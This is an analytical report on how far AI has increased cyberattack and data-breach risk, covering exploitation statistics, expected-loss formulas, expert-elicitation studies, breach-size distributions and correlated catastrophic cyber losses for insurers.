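Even if AI had doubled the number of flaws that attackers will eventually exploit, the lists of exploited flaws would not yet show a doubling. According to VulnCheck's figures for early 2026, attackers first used about 40% of exploited flaws within a month of publication, another 30% within a year, and 30% later. If the number of flaws published each month doubled overnight and stayed there, and each new flaw were as likely as before to be exploited eventually, the number of newly exploited flaws each month would be up by only 40% after a month and 70% after a year, and would take several more years to double.

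Some of the gap between published and exploited flaws is therefore due to delay. But delay can't explain why the number exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200, because that count gives flaws from every year the same amount of time to be exploited.

Late detection makes attack counts for recent periods look lower than they should be. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its zero-day totals may change as past incidents are discovered, and intruders using spyware such as BRICKSTORM can go undetected for more than a year. Other attacks are never recorded. An attack appears in Verizon's breach data only if it succeeds, someone notices it, and a contributor learns about it in enough detail. Verizon says that many breaches go unreported and that it does not claim to represent all of them.

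The number of known exploited flaws also depends on who is looking for attacks, and more people are probably looking after a year of alarming headlines. If more firms set up decoy systems or search for attacks on website plugins, the number rises even if attackers do nothing new. VulnCheck drew on 79 sources for the first evidence of attacks in early 2026, and it issued the CVE identifiers for 34 of the 495 exploited flaws itself.

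Published exploit code has become a less reliable early sign of attacks. VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August and is on course to review nearly 40% more than in 2025. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that AI-written fakes now commonly appear after a high-profile flaw is announced. VulnCheck most often rejects GitHub projects because they contain no exploit code.

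The hardest problem is that nobody can observe 2026 without AI. Additions to CISA's list were growing by 30% a year before the strongest models existed, and that growth might have slowed or sped up anyway as police arrested gangs, wars started or companies bought different software. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without early access to Mythos Preview is the closest to a controlled test, but it tracks only flaws, so the evidence on breaches is limited to comparing trends before and after those models appeared.

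### Has the danger been overhyped?

Garrity concludes that AI's ability to find flaws has been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today" and that its impact so far has been real but modest. He expects that giving defenders access to the best models will strengthen software more than it helps attackers.

Garrity's data end in June, and he accepts that it is too early to know whether exploitation will catch up. According to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026), Project Glasswing began only in April, and similar systems from Microsoft and OpenAI followed in May. Most attackers had to wait longer, because open-weight models of about that strength were not due until August at the earliest. In the first half of 2026, therefore, mostly defenders had the new tools.

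Later figures partly support him. Rapid7's count of exploited flaws was flat in the third quarter, and in October its vice president Christiaan Beek said that an explosion in exploitation "hasn't materialized". Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked described AI as playing a working part in an attack. Beek's view carries some weight because it goes against his company's interest and because in August he had warned that the time between a patch and an attack had shrunk to almost nothing. The main evidence against them both is the faster growth of CISA's list in October and November, but that is only two months of data.

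But a list of exploited flaws can miss an increase in breaches. It doesn't count victims, and it leaves out break-ins that don't require a software flaw, which made up most of the autumn wave according to the UK agency. Even if Garrity is right that attackers are exploiting only slightly more flaws, the number of victims could have risen as steeply as it appears to have in Japan.

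## How can the added breach risk be estimated?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much AI has added to breach risk. Analysts usually estimate risk by multiplying four things: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the loss from each success. Modest increases in all four can triple the expected loss. The effect is smaller if AI helps only with software flaws. Fewer than a third of breaches start with a flaw, so doubling those would increase all breaches by less than a third. In the most detailed published estimate, from December 2025, expected losses rose in seven of nine kinds of attack, though its authors advise against using the numbers for decisions.

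### Four factors that multiply

The standard formula is

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success.

The expected loss is the average loss over all the ways a year could go, weighted by their probability, so a 1% chance of losing $100 million contributes $1 million. To find what AI adds, an analyst calculates the expected loss with and without AI and takes the difference.

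Suppose that 100 criminal groups attack medical practices like the dental clinics, and that each group tries 200 practices a year. An attempt succeeds 2% of the time and costs the victim $250,000. The expected loss is

100 × 200 × 0.02 × $250,000 = $100 million.

AI then brings in 30% more groups and lets each group make 50% more attempts. It also raises each attempt's chance of success by 40% and the loss from each success by 10%, because intruders find more valuable data. (All these numbers are invented.) Since 1.3 × 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.1 is about 3, the expected loss rises to $300 million. An analyst who looked at only one factor would miss most of the increase, because no factor grew by more than half.

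The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of each step. To steal patient records, a group might have to get into the server, which works 10% of the time. It then needs an administrator's password, which it gets in 50% of the cases where it is already inside. Finally, it has to copy the records before anyone reacts, which works in 40% of the cases where it has the password. The 2% is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40. If AI makes each step 12% more likely to work, the whole attack becomes 40% more likely to succeed.

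The second and third percentages are conditional, meaning they apply only to attacks that got past the earlier steps. This matters because a practice with an unpatched server probably has weak passwords too. Suppose each of three steps works 80% of the time against the careless half of targets and 20% of the time against the careful half. An analyst who ignored the connection between the steps would multiply the three averages of 50% and get 12.5%, which is about half the true chance of 26% (half of 0.8³ plus half of 0.2³).

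AI can't raise a probability above 100%, so a step that already works 90% of the time can improve by only a ninth. The hardest steps have the most room for improvement, and the number of attempts has no such limit.

The four increases can also affect one another. If the 30 new groups are beginners who succeed half as often as the others, losses rise 2.7-fold instead of threefold. Losses also rise less if several groups attack the same practices, but they could rise more because profitable attacks attract more attackers.

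### When only one way in gets easier

AI may make one route into organisations much easier and leave the others as they were. If a share s of breaches starts with an exploited flaw, and that route grows m-fold, total breaches grow by

s × (m − 1).

If 31% of breaches start with flaws, as Verizon found, and those breaches double, the added breach risk is 0.31 × (2 − 1) = 31%. The formula also works for losses if s is the share of losses that starts with flaws and the average loss stays the same. That share was only 7% for the insurer Resilience.

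| Growth in breaches that start with a flaw | Increase in the total if s is 31% | Increase in the total if s is 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 16% | 4% |
| 2-fold | 31% | 7% |
| 5-fold | 124% | 28% |
| 10-fold | 279% | 63% |

This dilution makes a moderate increase in breaches through flaws look small in the total, but a very large one would still show. People can also check for an increase by looking at the share of breaches that come through flaws. If those breaches doubled and the other kinds didn't change, the share would rise from 31% to 47% (62 of every 131). If Verizon's next report again gives a share near 31%, and Verizon has collected its cases in the same way, breaches through flaws can't have doubled unless the other kinds did too.

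The formula holds only if AI doesn't change the number of breaches through other routes, which is already doubtful. Many of the autumn 2026 attacks that the UK's cyber agency described used leaked passwords and badly configured systems. If breaches through the other routes rise by half while breaches through software flaws double, total breaches rise by 66%, not 31%. Breaches through the other routes could also fall. If criminals who used to buy stolen passwords switch to exploits, some breaches through flaws replace breaches that would have happened anyway, and the total rises by less than 31%.

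The other assumption is that attackers have enough people to use every new opening. Someone has to search the victim's network, sort the data and negotiate the ransom. If a gang already has as many victims as it can handle, more openings don't add to total breaches, although the gang may pick richer victims.

*Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on countries' access to advanced AI, argues that skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of attacks and that AI is removing it. If so, attacks through every route can increase, and the dilution formula's estimate is far too low. The evidence up to the summer of 2026 fits a limit on labour, since Mosk found that when the large firms disclosed many more flaws, the number that attackers exploited did not rise. The autumn attacks involved huge numbers of automated attempts, which suggests that the limit is loosening.

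### SaferAI's nine scenarios

The research group SaferAI has applied the loss formula in the most detail. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack. They range from an amateur tricking a company into paying an invoice to the wrong account to a leading state's best hacking unit stealing weapons designs. The others are data theft with bought passwords, the theft and sale of logins, attacks that flood a website with traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity companies. At least four of the nine, the ransomware and sabotage attacks, start with a software flaw.

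For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the yearly loss if AI gave attackers no real help. They mostly used data from the previous two or three years, before many attackers had adopted AI, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. They took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 aims, such as getting in or moving to other machines, and included a step only if failing at it would make the attack fail.

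They then needed to know how much an AI system of a given ability would change each factor. They chose two benchmarks as indicators of ability: Cybench, which consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from bug bounty programmes. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts, for example, how likely attackers would be to get in if they had an AI that could solve every task up to a given one.

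The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For every factor and level of ability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers online and estimated again. A single scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round, so the human experts covered only one, ransomware against small companies. For the rest, the researchers used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different specialities.

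The researchers combined the answers by drawing each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which quantities depend on which and gives each one a range of possible values with probabilities. A computer then picked a random value for each factor from its range, multiplied the values and repeated this many times, a method called Monte Carlo sampling. This produced a spread of possible yearly losses instead of one number.

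In each round, the computer took all its values from the same expert, which kept a pessimist's answers together. Suppose one expert thinks AI triples both the number of attempts and their success rate, and another thinks it changes neither. Multiplying the two factors gives nine for the first expert and one for the second, an average of five. Averaging each factor across the experts first would give two for each, and a product of only four.

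### What the estimates showed

With AI at the level of the best systems in October 2025, expected losses were higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. They were higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve even the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. At the October 2025 level, expected losses rose most in the amateur invoice fraud scenario, because AI could already write personalised emails and research their recipients.

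Murray and colleagues left out scenarios where they expected AI to make little difference, so "seven of nine" isn't the share of all cyberattacks that AI helps with. The two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, are also doubtful. Expected losses fell in these scenarios partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but also partly because of how those experts expressed uncertainty.

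For quantities such as the size of a ransom, the researchers calculated the average as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. In an invented example, the baseline ransom is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $5 million, so the average is $1.58 million. If a simulated expert narrowed the range to between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, the average would fall to $1 million and the expected loss would fall by more than a third, even though the best guess stayed the same. The researchers saw this narrowing in several scenarios, so it may also have lowered some of the seven increases.

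No single factor explained most of the change across the scenarios. In some, AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly raised the chance of success or the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts argued that more attempts would attract the police and that attackers lacked the infrastructure for them. Later events have challenged this part of the study most, since officials in several countries described the autumn 2026 attacks as many more attempts against old weaknesses.

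### Where the experts disagreed

The researchers had both human and simulated expert estimates for ransomware against small companies. The simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human ones by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if the simulated figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each slightly less than half the human ones, the total is about ten times lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones.

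The human estimates aren't necessarily better. Their average lay above the range that held the middle half of the results, so at least three quarters of the results were below average. A few very high estimates must have pulled the average up, and with nine experts, those could have come from one or two people. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

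The experts' reasons are more useful than their totals because they show which questions further evidence could settle. On the number of attackers, some argued that technical skill isn't the main barrier to working in ransomware. Most ransomware criminals are affiliates, who use an established gang's tools and share the proceeds, and the gang has to accept them first. LockBit, for example, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work without a gang, using old ransomware code that anyone can download. Sceptics replied that victims are less likely to pay a group with no reputation.

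Some experts thought AI would mostly raise the chance of success for weaker groups, because strong ones already know what to do. That might change total losses very little if a few strong groups carry out most attacks. One expert pointed out that eight sellers of stolen access accounted for 80% of all listings, and said the same could be true of affiliates. Experts disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating ransoms, and several doubted that better arguments would sway a company with a policy of not paying.

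Experts find it easier to answer narrow questions about each factor separately, and everyone can see which answer causes a disagreement. But the model includes only what its designers chose. An expert who gives a single figure for total losses can also allow for effects the designers left out, such as defenders spending more after a bad year or attackers running out of easy targets. It would make sense to ask for both kinds of estimate and investigate any large difference.

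### What the models leave out

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers without further validation. They think the results are better suited to comparisons, such as deciding which kind of attack to worry about first.

Their models assume that every attacker in a scenario has full, unfiltered use of the AI system and that defenders don't improve at all. Both assumptions raise the estimate. The researchers suggest multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, and the dilution formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If AI triples the losses an attacker causes, but the attackers who use it are responsible for only a quarter of losses, total losses rise by 0.25 × (3 − 1), or 50%.

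Other gaps could make the estimates too low. The experts estimated average damage, and people find it hard to account for very rare, very large losses, such as those that hit many firms at once. The models also cover only existing kinds of attack. If AI made a new kind possible, the models would miss the added risk because they multiply a baseline, which would be zero for that attack.

Benchmark scores have also risen since the SaferAI researchers ran their models. At that time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55% of the Cybench tasks. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) rejected Cybench as an indicator because scores were so high. On that benchmark, current AI is close to the level that the SaferAI study treated as hypothetical.

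Anterola and colleagues give a best BountyBench score of no more than five out of 47. That result is probably out of date. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, had already solved five, and the SaferAI researchers noted that nobody had added newer models to the public ranking. Models that write exploits for the Chrome browser would very likely do better. The lack of a current score is a serious gap because the human experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench results than with Cybench results. Anyone updating the study could start by running a current model on BountyBench.

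### Estimates that rest on the authors' own numbers

According to the workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the field's main obstacle is that its work is scattered across benchmarks, safety arguments and partial estimates. Anterola and colleagues tried to bring some of this work together by translating AI companies' differently worded safety thresholds into expected harm so they could be compared. They chose most of the numbers themselves instead of asking a panel of experts.

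One study starts from other researchers' estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That total includes spending on defence. By comparison, people reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The study divides the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimates how much an AI as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add to each if anyone could buy access to it. For phishing attacks that steal logins, for example, it assumes that there are 80 million attempts a year, AI adds 20% more, 12% of the extra attempts succeed, and each success costs $10,000. This adds $19.2 billion a year. The increase across all ten kinds is $67.9 billion a year, or about 14% of the original total.

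The table shows how that total changes with the assumptions. All the figures are theirs except the last, which follows from their numbers.

| Assumption | Added loss a year |
|---|---|
| As published | $67.9 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion a year without AI | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year without AI | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can download the model | $135.8 billion |
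| Only vetted customers can use the model | $0.3 billion |
| The model never completes AISI's simulated network attack | $49.9 billion |
| Defensive AI prevents half of the added loss from simpler attacks | $43.1 billion |
| Existing attackers' success rates rise as well | $164.4 billion |

The model's measured hacking ability has little effect on the estimated added loss of $67.9 billion. The model succeeded in six of ten attempts on AISI's range, and Anterola and colleagues use that as the success rate for attacks on large companies. If it had never succeeded, the added loss would still be $49.9 billion, because most of the total comes from simpler attacks for which they assumed the increase. About half of the total comes from phishing and email fraud, which need no software flaw, so the $67.9 billion is not an estimate of the cost of AI-driven exploitation.

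The last row of the table matters because the published calculation counts only additional attempts. For the six kinds of attack that criminals carry out most, the calculation uses an assumed success rate that is higher for AI-assisted attempts than for ordinary ones. If attackers who are already active used the same model and succeeded as often, the added loss would more than double.

The estimated added risk depends most on who can use the model, and is over 200 times higher with public access than with vetted access. Anterola and colleagues have no measurements to support that gap, and they call for independent audits of how well companies keep attackers out. Even if the gap is real, it lasts only until someone publishes a similar model that anyone can download. Their firmest conclusion is that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion a year, because this holds across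 the whole range of baselines.

Their approach lets readers redo every step. But the authors adjusted the numbers for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, so agreement with that total is no evidence that any of them is right. The SaferAI estimates at least come with a record of what several people thought and why.

### Estimates for one organisation

The dental clinics would want to know their own chance of a breach, and a global total is little help with that. Shaffer and Voicu start from a public score for the probability that attackers will use a particular flaw within 30 days. They reduce it according to how well the organisation's defences work and convert the result into a daily rate. If the score for the Depot flaw is 20% and the clinics' defences stop half of all attacks, the probability is 10% over 30 days. At a constant rate, it is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, over 90 days.

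The public score covers use of the flaw anywhere in the world, so the result is probably too high for any single organisation. In the invented example, the group got into only 60 of Depot's 4,000 customers. An organisation can also misjudge its defences. Shaffer and Voicu point out that a security product that stops 70% of attacks and doesn't detect the rest will appear almost perfect in its own records.

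*A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (Peters and Eian, 2026) predicts which machines will be part of a security incident in the following week, without predicting which flaw attackers will use. The predictions are based on records of each machine's behaviour, settings and alerts. The data cover 110,924 machines in 23 organisations over 12 weeks. In an average week, about one machine in 750 was part of a reported incident.

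The method rated a machine that would have an incident as riskier than one that wouldn't about 90% of the time. The best single predictor was whether the machine had been in an incident the week before. That is useful to a security team, but it means the method is partly recognising trouble that has already started.

Both methods have trouble adding up connected risks: one overestimates the total and the other underestimates it. Shaffer and Voicu give the example of 15 flaws in one component, each with a 2% chance of exploitation. If the flaws are independent, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is 26%. If attackers would exploit either all of them or none, the chance is 2%, so assuming independence overstates the risk 13-fold.

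Peters and Eian found that incidents came in clusters, and that totals varied far more than they would if machines were affected independently. Their measure of this variation was about 37, compared with about 1 under independence. If that is a ratio of variances, typical swings were about six times as large as expected. Clustering doesn't change the average number of affected machines, but it makes both quiet and bad weeks more extreme. Assuming independence would therefore make a very bad week look much rarer than it is.

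Neither method isolates AI's contribution. Both rely on data from past attacks, so their estimates will rise after attackers become more active, whatever the reason. Their advantage is that an organisation can check each prediction within weeks by comparing it with what happened.

### Checking an estimate against real losses

Global estimates are much harder to check. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that a number is at least easier to prove wrong than a phrase such as "significantly higher". If a model predicts ten times the baseline damage and yearly losses don't visibly change, the modelers know to review it.

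That method can detect a tenfold rise but not a small one. If the yearly cost of cybercrime could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, an extra $68 billion would go unnoticed. Better-measured figures also change a lot for reasons other than AI. Losses per policy at Resilience, for example, fell by more than 70% in two years while AI was improving.

A natural experiment could detect smaller effects. Researchers would look for an event, unrelated to other trends, that gave some attackers better AI or made some victims more exposed to it. For example, suppose a company publishes an open-weight model that is much better than earlier ones at attacking web applications but no better at attacking phones. If breaches through web applications then rise and breaches through phones don't, the model is a plausible cause. If both rise, the cause is probably something else, such as a new gang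 or more thorough reporting.

Mosk's study of early access has this structure, but nobody seems to have published a similar study of breaches instead of flaws. Researchers would need records of when each intrusion happened and how the attacker got in, and most public counts give only the date each breach was reported. Attackers also adopt new models at different times, which makes the comparison less clear. Insurers and investigation firms have some of the necessary details, so they could probably do such a study sooner than university researchers.

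### Which inputs matter most

Because the factors are multiplied together, the estimate depends most on those whose highest and lowest plausible values differ by the largest ratio. For a percentage increase in breaches, the most important factor is probably the number of attempts per attacker, which is also one of the least well measured. In the 2025 espionage campaign, one operator may have been able to oversee about 25 attacks at once. The chance of success can at most double if attackers already succeed half the time. For an estimate in dollars, the loss without AI matters about as much as the number of attempts.

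Defenders' response is the only input in the table that could lower breach risk overall, but most of the estimates above set it to zero.

| Input | Best evidence so far | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per attacker | Records of the 2025 espionage campaign, and officials' accounts of the autumn 2026 attacks | Probably the largest, since it has no upper limit |
| Defenders' response | Patching records, and Mosk's study of early access | Could cancel or reverse the increase |
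| Attackers' access to strong models | Tests of filters, and the lag of open-weight models | Over 200-fold in the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, but only until a similar open-weight model appears |
| Attackers' spare capacity | Mosk's count of exploited flaws, which stayed level while disclosures rose | Could reduce the effect of extra flaws to nothing |
| Loss without AI | Surveys scaled up to the whole world | Tenfold for an answer in dollars, little for a percentage |
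| Loss per success | Insurance claims | Large, because a few cases make up much of the total |
| Share that starts with flaws | 31% of Verizon's breaches, 7% of Resilience's losses | More than fourfold |
| Chance of success | Simulated networks, and tests in which models reached real systems | At most double for easy targets, much more for hard ones |
| Number of attackers | Expert estimates | Probably moderate, because newcomers tend to be less skilled |

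## Could AI make very large, simultaneous losses more likely?

AI could greatly increase losses from cyberattacks in the worst years while barely changing them in a typical year. The main danger is that attackers exploit a flaw in widely used software before most of its users have installed the fix. But AI could also make such events rarer if vendors use it to fix that software first. Nobody can measure the net effect yet because such events are rare. None of the AI-assisted attacks publicly known by early December 2026 caused billions of dollars in losses across many organisations at once.

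### A few breaches account for most of the damage

The invented dental clinics lost 90,000 patients' records, which is an ordinary size for a reported breach. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) studied 1,713 US breaches between 2005 and 2017 that each exposed more than 10,000 records. One in ten exposed more than a million. The largest exposed three billion, about a fifth of the 14 billion records in the dataset.

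In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) found that the chance of a breach exposing at least V records is roughly proportional to 1/V^0.7, a pattern called a power law. Since 10^0.7 is about 5, breaches ten times as large are only about five times as rare. For every 100 breaches of around 100,000 records (10 million in total), there would be about 20 of a million (20 million) and four of ten million (40 million). Each group of larger breaches therefore exposes about twice as many records in total as the group before it.

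The average breach size therefore never stabilizes. It changes slowly for years and then jumps when a breach exceeds all previous ones. The jumps can't continue forever, since nobody can steal more records than the largest database holds, and Wheatley's earlier work found a limit on breach size.

Researchers disagree about whether very large breaches are becoming a bigger part of the total. In 2016, Wheatley and colleagues concluded that they were, while Edwards and colleagues concluded that they were not. In the 2019 paper, Wheatley and colleagues looked separately at breaches caused by outside hackers and found that these were becoming more frequent and larger. That may explain part of the disagreement, because the combined data also include lost laptops and accidental disclosures. All of these data predate today's AI models.

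Dollar losses are less skewed than record counts. Wheatley and colleagues cite an average cost of $148 a record for breaches of up to 100,000 records, but only $1 to $5 a record for those above 50 million. At $5 a record, a breach of 50 million records would cost $250 million, about 17 times as much as a breach of 100,000 records, although it involves 500 times as many records. Dollar losses are still very uneven. In one database of 1,579 breach-related losses above $100,000, the median was $1.5 million and the mean was $43 million.

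### When one fault reaches thousands of organisations

Even the largest losses at single companies have been small enough for insurers to absorb, according to *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026). The bigger concern is that many companies could lose money at the same time because they depend on the same software or supplier. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) points out that an exploit for a widely used component affects all the organisations running it at once. Suppliers are also concentrated, with three companies providing over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, according to *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper from the BIS and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors.

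Four past events show how differently a shared fault can play out.

NotPetya was destructive malware aimed at Ukraine in June 2017. It arrived through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and copied itself from machine to machine, partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier. It spread around the world through international companies with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk lost $250 million to $300 million, and the drug maker Merck reported losses of $870 million. According to Henderson and colleagues, companies that had not yet been hit helped contain the malware by switching off their computers as the news spread.

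Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that programs use to record their activity. Log4j was inside so many products that many organisations did not know they had it. Attackers started using the flaw almost immediately, but the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported in July 2022 that there had been less exploitation than many experts predicted. Defenders made a huge emergency effort, and it probably also helped that products used Log4j in different ways, so one exploit did not work equally well on all of them.

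The MOVEit attacks of 2023 most resemble the invented Depot case. Criminals calling themselves CL0P used a zero-day in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to copy data within days from the servers that ran it. The security firm Emsisoft counted more than 2,700 affected organisations. Many of them had never used MOVEit but had given data to a supplier that did. The criminals mostly took what was on the servers and did not shut down their victims' networks, which kept the losses down.

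A faulty update, not an attacker, caused the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. The company withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often needed manual repair.

| Event | How it reached many organisations | What limited it | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | A software update, then self-copying malware | Companies switched computers off | Over $10 billion, about $3 billion of it insured |
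| Log4Shell, 2021 | A component inside many products | Emergency patching, and probably differences between products | No reliable total |
| MOVEit, 2023 | Attacks on every server they could reach | Attackers took files but left networks running | About $1 billion |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | An automatic update | The company withdrew the update | $1.7 billion to $5.4 billion |

Currat and colleagues give the higher CrowdStrike figure, which covers only Fortune 500 companies, while Henderson and colleagues use the lower one for the whole event. Estimates of this well-documented outage differ threefold, so estimates of hypothetical disasters must be much less certain.

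The number of victims is also a poor guide to the cost. A failure at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 affected about 70,000 organisations and cost US companies an estimated $500 million to $650 million. An attack on one carmaker, Jaguar Land Rover, stopped production for five weeks and cost the UK economy about $2.5 billion. Long shutdowns seem to do more damage than data theft, so AI that lets criminals copy files from thousands of companies might cause smaller losses than a single piece of destructive malware.

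### Why the average hides the worst year

In this example with invented numbers, 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a breach in a year, and a breach at one firm doesn't affect the chance of a breach at another. On average, there are 100 breaches a year. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out across the firms, so even a 1-in-200 year, one so bad that it happens once in 200 years on average, has only about 126 breaches.

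Now add a 1% yearly chance that attackers exploit a shared flaw and breach 2,000 of the firms at once. The average rises to only

100 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 120.

But about one year in 100 now has some 2,100 breaches, so the 1-in-200 year goes from 126 to over 2,000.

| Situation | Average year | 1-in-200 year | Years with over 1,000 breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent breaches only | 100 | 126 | Practically none |
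| Shared-flaw event has a 1% yearly chance | 120 | 2,100 | 1 in 100 |
| Shared-flaw event has a 2% yearly chance | 140 | 2,100 | 1 in 50 |
| 1% chance, and independent breaches double | 220 | 2,200 | 1 in 100 |
| 1% chance, but the event hits half as many firms | 110 | 1,100 | 1 in 100 |

Doubling the frequency of shared-flaw events raises the average by only a sixth but makes disastrous years twice as common. Doubling independent breaches nearly doubles the average without making disastrous years more common. A rise in breach reports like Japan's in October 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the risk of disastrous years, unless many of the reports trace back to one flaw or supplier.

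The 1-in-200 figure can also be misleading. It stays at about 2,100 when the chance of a shared-flaw event doubles, because it measures the size of losses in a rare year and the event is no larger. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital for a 1-in-200 year, so an insurer in this example could see no change in that figure even though its chance of a disaster had doubled.

Insurers normally reduce risk by covering more customers. If an insurer covers 10,000 independent firms, its losses in a 1-in-200 year are 26% above average. With 100,000 firms, they are only 8% above average. But if a shared flaw hits a fifth of the firms, losses in a 1-in-200 year are about 17 times the average, however many firms the insurer covers. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) shows mathematically that spreading customers in the way that best evens out ordinary losses does not protect an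 insurer if those customers share a cloud provider that fails.

### How AI could make such events more common or larger

AI could give attackers more flaws that affect many organizations at once. Widely used programs are an obvious place to search because each flaw found there exposes the most potential victims. In May 2026, Google reported on criminals who had a zero-day that AI probably found and were planning a small version of the MOVEit attacks.

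AI could also increase the number of victims per flaw. The group in the invented example got into 60 of Depot's 4,000 customers, but an automated attack could have tried all of them. At the patching pace assumed earlier for Depot's customers, attackers who start five days after the patch find more than three times as many unprotected as those who start after 80 days. Faster exploit writing could therefore make an event much larger even if AI found no new flaws.

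Cameron Brown and Daniel Carr of the reinsurer Ariel Re argue in Insurance Day's *AI, cyber risk and the pace of loss* that AI will bring losses closer together in time instead of raising them all evenly. Victims hit at the same time compete for the same help. Satter (2026) reports in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* that the Israeli security company Sygnia reached its limit on 29 October, when another client reported a breach. If response firms could take on 300 new victims a month (an invented number), they would need almost seven months to take on 2,000 simultaneous victims. Those at the back of the queue would be out of action for longer, which would increase their losses.

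AI services may themselves become a shared weakness. CyberCube's *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting* suggests that if companies come to depend on AI for core operations, a failure at one model provider could disrupt many industries at once. Such a failure could happen without an attacker, as the CrowdStrike outage did.

Attackers also need a reason to cause damage on this scale. Most criminals want ransoms, and the extra income from crippling thousands of companies isn't worth the police attention. NotPetya, which the US and UK governments blamed on the Russian military, did so much damage because its makers wanted to destroy data. AI makes such malware easier to build. That doesn't give anyone a motive, but it could increase the number of groups able to build it, including some that are less careful about where it spreads.

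### How AI could make them rarer or smaller

Defenders have the most reason to check the software whose flaws could cause the largest losses. Project Glasswing's first partners included makers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services. If they remove a large share of the flaws that attackers would have found, simultaneous losses from a shared flaw become less frequent. Currat and colleagues think this could make cyber risk easier to insure.

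The benefit will probably be uneven. Brown and Carr expect actively developed software to improve, while old industrial systems that are hard to patch remain exposed. Small suppliers are also likely to miss out. MOVEit was less well known than Windows or Chrome, but it held files for thousands of organisations. A vendor like Harrow can be as important to its customers as Microsoft and still not be offered early access.

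Faster detection would make an event smaller even if it didn't prevent it. If a security company notices an attack on the first few victims and warns everyone else within an hour, many can disconnect the affected program. In the illustration, halving the number of firms an event hits lowers the 1-in-200 year from 2,100 to 1,100, but lowers the average by only ten. Automated attacks tend to be easy to notice, which helps with early detection. But an attack that reaches every target within minutes would leave no time for a warning, whereas the companies that saved themselves from NotPetya by switching off their computers had hours.

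The increase in victims per flaw is the best supported of these effects. Systems such as exploit_agent already turn patches into attacks automatically, and most organisations still take weeks to finish patching. It is much harder to say whether attackers will find more usable shared flaws than before, because that depends on how many flaws vendors fix first.

### Scenarios are not forecasts

Analysts often estimate catastrophic losses by describing a hypothetical event in detail and calculating what it would cost if it happened. To turn that figure into a forecast, they must also estimate how likely the event is, and that estimate is usually the weakest part.

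The best-known scenario for a very large loss comes from *Business Blackout*, a 2015 study by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge. In this hypothetical event, attackers damage power generators in the north-eastern United States and 93 million people lose electricity. The study put the cost to the US economy at $243 billion, and at more than $1 trillion in the most severe version. News reports tend to cite the trillion-dollar figure without saying that it comes from the most severe version of a hypothetical event. The scenario involves sabotage of a power grid, so the study does not estimate the cost of a software flaw shared by many organizations.

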